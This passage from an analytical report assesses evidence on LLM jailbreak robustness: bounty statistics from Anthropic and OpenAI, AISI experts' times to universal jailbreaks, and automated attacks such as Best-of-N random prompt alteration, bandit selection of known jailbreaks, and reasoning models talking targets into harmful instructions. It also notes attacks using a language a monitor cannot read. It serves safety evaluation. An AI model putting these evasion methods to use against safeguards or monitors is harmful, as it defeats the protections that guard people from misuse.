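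The evidence for the first redesign has the same weakness. Anthropic's claim that it cut successful attacks per attempt by more than half comes from comparing 13 discoveries with two, and the same test gives a probability of about 25%. The three newer systems all read input and output jointly, so they can be counted together, which strengthens the evidence. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to those systems, and the probability in a comparison with the older design drops to about 4.5%. Choosing which rows to combine after seeing the numbers makes it easier to reach 5% than the calculation assumes, so this is only moderate evidence, but it makes it more likely than not that the shared design helps. There is almost no basis for ranking the three newer systems against each other.

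These calculations all treat the queries as independent, but one tester may send thousands of them while refining a single idea, so the real uncertainty is wider.

For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the bounty's eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their grading rubrics, to practise on. It raised the top reward to $35,000, added 5% for each extra answer that reached three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. The practice material and higher top reward should have made testers more effective, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are. Lower pay for partial success has the opposite effect, because a tester with an attack that answers six of the eight questions has less reason to finish or report it, even though it would have counted as high-risk.

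The change in access could also have affected the rate. Testers of the later systems no longer had to spend credits on queries, so they may have sent more queries for each idea. That would lower the number of discoveries per query even if the classifiers were equally strong. Anthropic excluded users whose refusal rate was 5% or less, to remove people who were using the free access for something other than testing, but this does not correct for testers who sent more queries per idea.

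The models behind the classifiers also changed. Anthropic argues that this hardly matters because its earlier work found that the classifiers account for most of the robustness. A cleaner comparison would randomly assign testers to the old or new system without telling them which, and use the same questions and rewards for both.

The discovery times are even harder to compare than the rates. Testers reported the hours themselves, and the averages cover universal jailbreaks for the first two systems but all high-risk vulnerabilities for the third. Anthropic describes the production-grade system's 30 hours as the highest minimum discovery time of the four, but that figure comes from a single discovery, and the shortest of 13 discovery times will nearly always be lower than a single one. Anthropic treats the rate as its primary measure because the other measures depend more heavily on how much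 testing each system received.

A footnote reports that the bounty for the two-stage system missed universal jailbreaks, which matters more than any of these comparisons. Bounty hunters sent the system 569,000 queries, but no single jailbreak got it to answer all the questions as fully as an unguarded model would. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with what Anthropic describes as substantial effort and automated tools.

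The rule of three could not have revealed this, because its bound covers only people who work like the bounty hunters. Anthropic does not say how many experts there were or how long they took, so the footnote does not give enough information to calculate a corrected rate. But it fairly directly refutes the inference that, because the bounty found no universal jailbreak, none exists.

For the production-grade system, Anthropic reports only the bounty result. In about 1,736 hours of testing, no jailbreak got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar testing. The 2024 prototype went longer without one. The bounty result doesn't show how the experts mentioned in the two-stage system's footnote would have fared against its successor.

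### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025, but its announcements include very little about the results. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users, and set a ten-level challenge. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. Applicants had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan.

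In the April 2026 round for GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept the $25,000 prize but halved the number of questions to five and accepted attacks only through Codex Desktop. It no longer advertised a fixed reward for getting all the questions answered using several prompts, though it could still pay smaller amounts for partial wins. The permanent private programme that began in July 2026 pays $50,000.

OpenAI announced the permanent programme without saying how many people had joined the GPT-5.5 round, how long they had worked or whether anybody had won. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 announcements gave none of these details about the rounds before them either. Outsiders cannot tell from these announcements whether hundreds of skilled people failed to win a bounty, whether it attracted only ten casual entrants, or whether it paid out in the first week.

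Confidentiality terms prevent participants from publishing their findings themselves. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Anthropic's current terms are similar, and forbid participants to reveal the jailbreaks, the questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or who else took part. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Anthropic keeps the right to publish anything they submit, indefinitely.

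Developers have an obvious reason to keep jailbreak techniques secret, since a published jailbreak might work for weeks before the developer could block it, and perhaps on other companies' models after that. That reason doesn't extend to the number of active testers, their hours, their queries or how many questions the best attempt answered, because these figures don't seem useful to an attacker. Anthropic published all of them except query counts for its first bounty, and published query counts for later campaigns. When the developer alone decides which rounds to describe, it can leave out the bad ones, and readers will then overestimate the safeguards even if every published figure is correct.

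Besides bounties, OpenAI cites its own searches and outside testing. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips for automated searches for universal jailbreaks, along with work by external testers. It says that OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its newer flagship, is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites offline tests and internal and external testing. These claims describe effort and the direction of change. To estimate the remaining risk, an outsider would also need the number of failures and the conditions under which testers found them.

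### What counts as universal

Developers use the phrase "no universal jailbreak" as though it had a standard meaning. In the bounties it has meant several things.

| Programme | Questions | What a winning jailbreak had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty, 2024 | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
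| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 8, on chemical weapons | Satisfy an automated grader on all eight, in a way that Anthropic judged to be one jailbreak |
| Anthropic's tests of four systems, published January 2026 | 8, on the same four kinds of weapon | Answer all eight with at least half the detail; more than five counted as high-risk |
| Anthropic's current bounty | A confidential set, on biology | Use a new technique that works across the set, with payment on a sliding scale at Anthropic's discretion |
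| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty, 2025 | 10, on biology and chemistry | Answer all ten with one prompt, from a fresh chat, without triggering moderation |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, 2026 | 5, on biology | Answer all five under the same conditions, in Codex Desktop |
| OpenAI's permanent programme, from July 2026 | Number not announced | Defeat a predefined biosafety challenge |

The number of questions strongly affects whether a jailbreak counts as universal. Assuming for simplicity that the questions are independent, a jailbreak with an 80% chance of working on each one would answer every question in a five-question challenge 33% of the time, in an eight-question challenge 17% of the time and in a ten-question challenge 11% of the time. A developer that sets more questions is therefore more likely to be able to report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, even though the jailbreak is just as useful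 to an attacker.

This is a problem because a jailbreak can do harm without answering every question. Anthropic's own definition in its first paper requires a jailbreak to work on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, not all of them. The nine reported jailbreaks that answered more than six of ten questions in the first bounty came reasonably close to that, at least by the grader's generous standard. The high-risk category in the later tests is an improvement because the headline figure now includes jailbreaks that answer six or seven of eight questions.

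OpenAI's threshold is also strict in requiring a single prompt, whereas Anthropic looks for a strategy, which may involve adjusting the prompt for each question or using a program to write the prompts. OpenAI's requirement of a fresh chat also seems to rule out attacks that build up over a conversation, which testers often used in Anthropic's first bounty. And OpenAI pays nothing for an attack that triggers moderation, though an attacker with spare accounts might consider it a success.

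An advantage of the moderation condition is that it tests more of the safeguards at once, including some that act on suspicious behaviour and not just on the text of a single answer. The public challenge did not include safeguards that act on behaviour. A jailbreak that took 300 blocked attempts to develop might be hard to develop on a real account. Neither company's published bounty results give a figure for how often such safeguards would have stopped a successful tester.

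Even similar-sounding requirements that a jailbreak answer every question in enough detail can differ between results in one paper. For three of the four systems in its January 2026 study, Anthropic reports how many jailbreaks answered all eight questions with half as much detail as an unguarded model. For the fourth, a two-stage system, it says only that none answered them all with a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's, which is a higher bar. Some of the five high-risk attacks on that system could therefore have been universal by the standard used for the other three.

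### What the rewards can buy

A tester's expected pay per hour is the reward multiplied by the chance of earning it in that hour. If safeguards improve and the chance halves, the reward has to double to keep the same tester interested. A falling number of discoveries is therefore hard to read as progress, because the safeguards may have become stronger or the best testers may have moved on to other work.

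*Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) studied bounty programmes for ordinary software flaws. Within a programme, the probability of finding another bug fell so quickly that higher rewards could hardly make up for it. Researchers had strong incentives to switch to newly launched programmes, where the easy bugs were still available. An older programme can therefore receive fewer reports simply because its testers have left.

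The published figures for jailbreaks fit this pattern but are too sparse to confirm it. If the measured rates are right, discoveries per query fell by a factor of 3.7 between the oldest and newest of Anthropic's four systems. The maximum reward in those campaigns rose by a factor of 1.4, from $25,000 to $35,000. On those figures, the expected return per query fell by more than half, even for a tester who always earned the maximum.

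The first bounty paid $95,000. Excluding almost $3,000 for survey responses, that comes to about $19 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours. The public challenge paid about $15 an hour. For the production-grade system, a hunter who found one universal jailbreak every 1,736 hours and always earned the full $35,000 would make about $20 an hour, but nobody in that test found one. These averages don't show the risk of earning nothing. In the public challenge, four entrants shared the money and more than 300 people got none.

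Few skilled security testers would accept such terms for the money alone. Many are also motivated by curiosity, reputation or concern about the risk, and the public challenge ran for two days before there was any prize. But non-disclosure agreements limit the reputation testers can gain, and may leave a student who needs a paper with nothing to publish. That may discourage some of the people with the most original ideas.

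Testers can also find paid work elsewhere. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the maximum applies to exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's general bug bounty, which is separate from the biology programme. This is more than three times the $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak. The gap does not prove that OpenAI undervalues jailbreaks, because the two jobs require different skills and the higher figure is a maximum for rare cases, but it does show what a large technology company will pay when it badly wants to hear about a flaw. The Decoder pointed out in 2025 that universal jailbreaks become more valuable as models become more capable. If so, rewards have to keep up with a jailbreak's value to others as well as the time it takes to find.

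Anthropic's maximum reward rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and then to $35,000, and OpenAI's doubled between 2025 and 2026. Whether rewards are rising fast enough depends on how quickly jailbreaks become harder to find, and that rate is very uncertain because there have been few discoveries.

The form of the reward also affects what developers learn. In its first bounty, Anthropic paid for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and it acknowledged that testers might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive to continue. Its later bonuses for fuller answers partly addressed this. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds reserved the main prize for the first universal jailbreak. After that, a tester with a different method had little to gain by finishing it, so OpenAI might learn of one universal jailbreak and never hear about others. Anthropic now pays for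 every novel jailbreak, which is better, but testers still earn nothing for submitting the duplicates that a Good-Turing estimate needs.

New models complicate the comparison with ordinary software. Each release gives bounty hunters a new target, which should draw them back, and OpenAI's permanent programme moves to newer models as they arrive. But the old model then leaves the programme, as GPT-5.5 did in July 2026, and attackers can keep working on it for as long as it is available.

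### The case for bounties

Despite these limitations, developers can get a great deal from bounties if they use them mainly to find failures. A successful submission is strong evidence of a vulnerability, regardless of the number of testers or the odds against them, because it demonstrates a failure that the developer can reproduce and repair. A lack of submissions, however, is weak evidence that no jailbreaks exist.

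Bounties and public challenges have found flaws. Testers discovered four universal jailbreaks, by the half-detail standard, in Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, and the company has since replaced that design. The deployment error in the first bounty is perhaps a better example of what these programs can find, because testing the classifiers in isolation would have missed it. Anthropic now lists reliable infrastructure as a security requirement and reports that several similar bugs created effective jailbreaks during development and testing.

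Human testing also provides a check on automated testing. Anthropic warns that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests can fit its safeguards to a limited set of cases. To compare its later classifiers, Anthropic collected about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had never been used to train those classifiers. Bounty data therefore remain useful after the contest ends, although old attacks become a weaker test as developers learn to block them.

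HackerOne, which makes money from such programmes and so has an interest in promoting them, argues that a broad community brings creativity and persistence that internal teams lack. The argument is still plausible, because outsiders do not share all of the assumptions that a developer's employees make about how the system will fail. The two tests of 2024 and 2025 cannot settle the question, because the statistical difference between their discovery rates is too small.

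Bounties are also cheap for a company that sells a frontier model. Anthropic paid $150,000 in total for about 8,400 hours of testing in its first bounty and the public challenge, and raising the top reward tenfold would have added nothing in a round that nobody won. Staff time, computing and HackerOne's services would add to the total.

Unlike a campaign before release, a permanent bounty can also find failures that an update introduced months after launch, because testers work against the classifiers currently in service. Anthropic says it also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects attacks, and to provide one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks already circulating in public. In May 2025 it began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or forums. These reports come from outside the pool of selected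 testers and can reveal attacks that their finders decided not to sell to Anthropic.

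## How long expert testers take to break safeguards

Anthropic did not say how long experts needed to beat its two-stage classifier system, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of its own testers' times. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The time they needed rose from ten minutes for one leading model to more than seven hours for another released six months later, which is a large improvement but still only about one working day.

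### What the clock measures

AISI measures how long its own experts take to find one attack that works across a range of harmful requests. They pose as attackers with the developer's cooperation and report what they find. Xander Davies, who works on this testing, described it in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk that FAR.AI published. By then his team had been attacking models for two years, working with most of the leading developers. Its members bring methods from earlier tests to each new model, and the measured time excludes the time they spent learning those methods.

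Expert testers can also have much better access than an attacker. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI information that customers don't see: the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. AISI did not describe what access testers had when it measured the times in its Trends Report, and OpenAI did not describe it for the GPT-5.5 test, so the published times may come from rather different conditions.

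AISI explains how it measured these times only briefly, in its chart captions. The ten-minute and seven-hour results measure the time until an expert had a universal attack with a high rate of compliance. For a second set of comparisons, the attack also had to elicit forbidden information about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. This is a stricter test, because a model can comply with a request and get the answer wrong. It is unclear from the captions whether the time includes building tools or waiting for automated runs, or whether two experts working together for three hours count as three hours or six. Davies called the measure "pretty rough" and said his team was working on better ones.

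Time to jailbreak counts only the hours a successful tester spent, while a bounty's pooled hours include everyone's work. If a hundred people each spend ten hours on a system and one of them finds a universal jailbreak after eight, the time to jailbreak is eight hours, but the bounty has produced one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. AISI's seven hours are therefore not directly comparable with the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's public challenge, which include the work of many participants, most of whom failed. The discovery times from Anthropic's later bounties are closer to AISI's measure.

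The time to the first successful jailbreak also doesn't measure how many others exist, and there can be many. AISI says its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's comparison covers two unnamed models, both released in 2024 or 2025, and both tests used requests about biological misuse. The expert used an already public attack on the earlier model but had to develop a new one for the later model. The two attacks performed about equally well.

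The two times therefore measure different kinds of work. The ten minutes covers finding and applying somebody else's attack, but not the time its inventor spent developing it. The comparison is still fair from an attacker's point of view, since an attacker could also have used the public attack, and a developer deserves credit for blocking it. But the forty-fold gain is easy to lose. If the new jailbreak had leaked before the developer fixed it, the next person might have needed only minutes to break the safeguards.

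Luck could explain some of the difference, because AISI timed only one success on each model. Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes. If the two models were equally hard to break, and an expert was equally likely to succeed in every minute of work, the later model would take at least 42 times as long as the earlier one with probability 1/(1 + 42), or about 2.3%. The later model probably was harder to break, but how much harder is very unclear. On the same assumption about experts, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average times runs from about 1.1 (42/39) to about 1,600 (42 × 39).

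Real attacks take several steps, so their times probably vary less than this assumption implies, which would make the true interval narrower. But AISI presented the pair as an example of significant progress, and a pair chosen for its contrast tends to exaggerate the usual change.

AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of defence, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Davies has not seen evidence that the main cause is smarter models understanding the situation well enough to refuse, which people considered possible when he entered the field.

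Davies's evidence comes from a public competition, run by AISI and Gray Swan, to attack a range of models. AISI compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, with its average resistance to the competition's attacks. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The correlation is about 0.31, and Davies acknowledged that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. The models' developers had invested very different amounts in defence, which could hide a stronger relationship among models with identical safeguards. The data also measure how often attacks succeeded, and AISI has not published a similar comparison for time to jailbreak.

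OpenAI's figures fit the same explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship in July 2026, was more capable than GPT-5.5 but responded safely to 94.3% of severe biological requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September after OpenAI had improved its robustness training, reached 99.8%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Greater capability could even make a system easier to attack. AISI gives the example of an attacker and a model communicating in a language that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

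### Uneven protection

The seven-hour result came from one of the most heavily defended domains. Davies described another model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times for recent models also varied by developer, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Open-weight models took very little time to jailbreak, because attackers can easily remove even their refusal training.

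AISI's explanation is that developers build some safeguards for a single category of request, and that a category is easier to defend if it has few legitimate uses. Cybersecurity has many legitimate uses, since a defender testing a network needs much of the same help as an attacker.

In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, the monitoring system also did better on biology, flagging 94.8% of high-risk biological examples and 80.6% of high-risk cyber examples, though the cyber set may simply have been harder. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, however, the model refused 59% of cyber jailbreak prompts but only 5.8% of high-risk biological ones. OpenAI had generated these prompts to beat its earlier models, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. But they suggest that biology's stronger protection comes mostly from the safeguards around the model, which AISI also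 thinks account for much of the progress.

AISI found that, even within one category, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. An attacker who needs thirty answers may get several of them this way.

### Newer tests at OpenAI

OpenAI reports that the universal cyber jailbreak AISI developed for GPT-5.5 in six hours also worked in agentic sessions, where the model uses tools over many turns. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects a serious attack to need dozens or hundreds of turns. AISI's jailbreak was therefore close to the failure the safeguards were meant to prevent.

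OpenAI says its final configuration blocked the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other external campaigns, but this does not cover the one AISI found. The time a fresh expert needs to break the repaired system would be more useful to know, but AISI could not provide that figure because of the configuration fault.

OpenAI reports a better result for biology but doesn't say how long the jailbreaks took. Persistent expert red-teamers could get the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks, and the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity ones.

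GPT-5.6 followed eleven weeks later, with new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its previous models. AISI attacked the system over several rounds, with fixes in between, and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round that OpenAI had reported by launch, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

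Jailbreaking still took only hours despite a tenfold increase in blocking. The safeguards may still have become harder for outsiders to beat, since AISI's detailed access could have offset the improvement. To separate the two effects, AISI would have to attack both models with the same access.

OpenAI tested its safeguards against the best universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of tasks on a hacking benchmark under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after further repairs. This result does not predict how long the next jailbreak will take to find.

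Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. Four private organisations also tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which considered how far an attack got past the policies and how much of the model's ability it preserved. OpenAI does not say how many hours they worked, so outsiders cannot calculate even a rule-of-three bound on how often such testers would find a jailbreak. OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then added mitigations. Many of the internal testers could see the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which probably helped. Their success is a good reason not to read much into the private organisations' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak, although the two groups may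 have attacked different versions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports refusal rates instead of testing time. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts to beat earlier models. To reduce this bias, OpenAI took half of them from an attacking model it had kept out of Astra's training. The refusal rate also cannot be converted into the hours a tester would need to break the safeguards. If ten such prompts had independent chances of success, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time, but the attacker would then face the classifiers and would still not have a universal jailbreak.

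AISI has published little about jailbreak times since the Trends Report. Judging by their titles, only one of the AISI red team's posts in 2026 was about jailbreaks, and it introduced an automated attack. Most of the others were about how models behave without a malicious user, or how well monitors catch misbehavior.

The data in the table below come from AISI for the unnamed models and from OpenAI for its own models. "Not stated" means the published account of the test gives no time. "Not checked" means a test may or may not have taken place. AISI also tested Claude Fable 5, but the table leaves it out because that release needs a fuller account.

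| Model | Domain | Tester | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | AISI | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a public attack |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological misuse | AISI | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new attack |
| Another unnamed model | Biological misuse | AISI | About 5 hours | Jailbroken |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | AISI | About 10 minutes | Jailbroken |
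| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak; final repairs unverified |
| GPT-5.5 | Biology | Expert red-teamers | Not stated | The model failed, but a classifier caught the high-priority jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | AISI | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber and biology | Four private organisations | Not stated; over a month of testing | OpenAI says it fixed all findings before launch |
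| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber; others not specified | Four private organisations | Not stated | No qualifying jailbreak |
| Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

FAR.AI's independent tests measure difficulty by cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. At a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, that would pay for 28 hours of an expert's time, which is probably more than AISI needed for many of its jailbreaks. The results don't contradict each other, because FAR.AI ran automated combinations of common techniques, while AISI's experts had inside information and attacked versions that OpenAI was still repairing. Other attackers could spend less than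 FAR.AI's estimate, which is based on one set of attacks.

### How much protection a few hours give

The value of a few hours' delay depends on the attacker. In biology, OpenAI's main concern at its current risk threshold is a novice who wants help making a known threat. It expects a novice to need repeated, tailored advice, which frequent refusals or bans would disrupt. AISI thinks a novice would need far longer than its expert's seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak. The novice would also lack the feedback that AISI had on GPT-5.6 and would be using accounts that the developer can close. The added protection against novices is therefore probably substantial.

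AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, the domain where a few hours of expert work matter least as a barrier. The attackers OpenAI has in mind there include mid-tier states and criminal operations, which can employ their own experts. Six hours is little work for them, and they only have to do it once per jailbreak. In a separate test of GPT-5.5's abilities, AISI had the model attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step job that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulation left out defensive tools that real networks often have, and AISI also had a version of the model that refused less for its capability tests. A group that could use this ability on many networks would soon save more time than it had spent on the jailbreak.

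AISI's testers had privileged access, so an ordinary attacker would need longer than they did, which supports the optimists. Nobody knows how much longer, because none of these tests had the same experts attack one system both with and without that access. But ordinary attackers can trade jailbreaks with each other, which gives them an advantage of their own.

The small samples weaken both the sceptical and the optimistic reading. If an expert's chance of success is constant over time, a single break that took six hours is compatible with an average of about 1.6 to 240 hours. That range is too wide to show whether experts would usually break GPT-5.5's safeguards within a few hours or need more than a day. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 is stronger evidence than any single break time, and it supports the sceptical reading.

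A flat trend would be hard to interpret even with more data. Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If both sides improve equally fast, the time to jailbreak will stay at a few hours, even though someone using last year's methods would now need weeks. AISI could test this by timing both an old set of methods and its best current ones on each new model. Davies expected attacks to become more complex and thought developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

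Strong safeguards on one model also matter less if a comparable model is easy to break. AISI argues that they can still provide an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer may be short, because in 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If experts can break a developer's cyber safeguards with a new jailbreak after a few hours of work, the developer can provide that buffer only if it keeps finding and blocking jailbreaks before many people use them.

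## Whether automation lowers the skill and cost of attack

The number of people who use a jailbreak before the model's developer blocks it depends partly on how much skill and money it takes. Automation could lower the skill needed to invent a jailbreak, the skill needed to reuse someone else's, or the computing cost of searching for one, and evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others. The evidence is clearest for reuse, because software can now choose, adapt and deliver known kinds of attack for someone who understands none of them. It is weaker for invention, because human experts designed and tuned the software that found new attacks. The computing cost of finding a jailbreak was very low for 2024 models and seems to be much higher for the best-defended models of 2026.

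### Searching by repetition

A request that a language model refuses nine times may succeed on the tenth, especially if the text changes slightly each time. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes an attack that exploits this. A program makes random changes to a harmful request and sends one version after another until the model complies or the program reaches a set number of attempts, N.

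"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested automated rewording and other alterations of prompts on models from 2024, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. An answer counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete, and people reviewed every answer the automated grader flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. With up to 10,000 altered attempts at each request, the figure rose to 78%.

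| Attempts per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41%, $14 | 49%, $9 | 11%, $34 |
| 1,000 | 63%, $135 | 74%, $87 | 30%, $343 |
| 10,000 | 78%, $1,352 | 89%, $866 | 50%, $3,428 |

The dollar figures are the published totals for the target model and the grader together. For most models, the success rate came close to a power law:

−ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

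The constants a and b differ between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple arithmetic on the table's figures for 100 and 1,000 attempts gives an a of about 3.2 and a b of about 0.28. With those values, the formula predicts 78% at 10,000 attempts, which matches the observed result. At 100,000 attempts,

3.2 × 100,000^(−0.28) ≈ 0.13

so the predicted success rate is e^(−0.13), or about 88%, at a cost of around $13,500. Each tenfold increase in spending gets rid of a bit less than half of the remaining failures.

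Hughes and colleagues made similar forecasts, using the first 1,000 attempts to predict the result after 10,000. The forecasts for text were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points and were consistently too low for the models easiest to break. One correction removed most of the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text but overshot by 32 points when the model received the requests as images. The 88% is therefore a rough guess.

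The power law comes from averaging over requests of different difficulty. If each attempt at a request has a chance p of success, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially and so much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that each request in Hughes and colleagues' data follows this pattern. But a request with a p of 1 in 100 will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts, while one with a p of 1 in 100,000 has a 99% chance of failing every time. As N grows, only the hard requests still affect the average failure rate, so it falls more slowly.

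Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of requests with chance of success p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. The share of requests with a chance of success below some small p is then proportional to p^b. With a b of 0.28, the share below 1 in 100,000 would be a little over half as large as the share below 1 in 10,000, so very hard requests are common. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, had no such group of very hard requests. Every request succeeded within the budget, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

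Later work suggests that the law is only an approximation. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had found that the curve becomes exponential at very large N, which *Escaping Alignment* describes as a likely effect of small datasets. In a set of 159 requests, for example, the average follows the hardest request's exponential curve once N is so large that only that request still affects the curve's shape. A larger set would probably contain harder requests, so the change would occur at a larger N.

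An attacker with a particular project needs answers to specific requests, so a high average success rate across requests is not enough. If each attempt at a request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a program would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Switching models might not help much, because Hughes and colleagues found that mostly the same requests were hard on different models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

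The search also produces little that is reusable. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful text prompts, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time, and each new request needed its own search. The method can find task-specific jailbreaks inexpensively, but it is poorly suited to finding a universal one.

Thousands of failed attempts are also easy to notice, and the published costs exclude the cost of replacing banned accounts. The table shows roughly how much limiting attempts would help. If bans limited an attacker to 100 attempts per request instead of 10,000, success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall from 78% to 41%. A classifier that made every attempt ten times less likely to work would force the attacker to make roughly ten times as many attempts, so a 63% success rate would cost about $1,350 instead of $135. That is still not much of an obstacle to a serious attacker, so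 a developer would need to combine several such improvements.

Some developers seem to have raised the cost of attack. In 2024, $9 was enough to break GPT-4o on about half of the HarmBench requests, whereas FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000 in its 2026 tests. Universal jailbreaks are harder to find, so we can't use the two figures to calculate how fast the cost rose.

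Skill can replace a lot of computing. Hughes and colleagues combined their random search with a known jailbreak that, on its own, worked on only 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combination needed 218 attempts per request to reach the success rate that random search alone reached with 6,000. Each attempt used a much longer prompt, so the cost fell proportionally less than the number of attempts.

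### Reusing jailbreaks without understanding them

Someone who has collected dozens of published jailbreaks still has to work out which ones suit a given model. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) automates that choice with bandit algorithms, which try the available jailbreaks, record which ones succeed and choose those more often. Even with the 60 best jailbreaks removed and only the worst ten left, three of these algorithms succeeded about half the time on average across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for a program that gave every jailbreak the same chance.

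This makes reuse easier, but it depends on jailbreaks that people have already invented. If a developer blocks whole families of known techniques, the program has fewer jailbreaks to choose from.

Reasoning models work through a problem in private notes before they answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four of them to talk nine target models into giving harmful instructions. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each had a ten-turn conversation with each target about each of 70 requests, on subjects from cybercrime to poisons, without human intervention. Three models graded the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

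The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Even with all four attackers' successes combined, the rate for individual targets ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to 3% (two requests) for Claude 4 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 61%. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top score on 90% of the requests across all its targets, but Qwen3 did so on only 13%, largely because it tended to reveal its tactics to the target.

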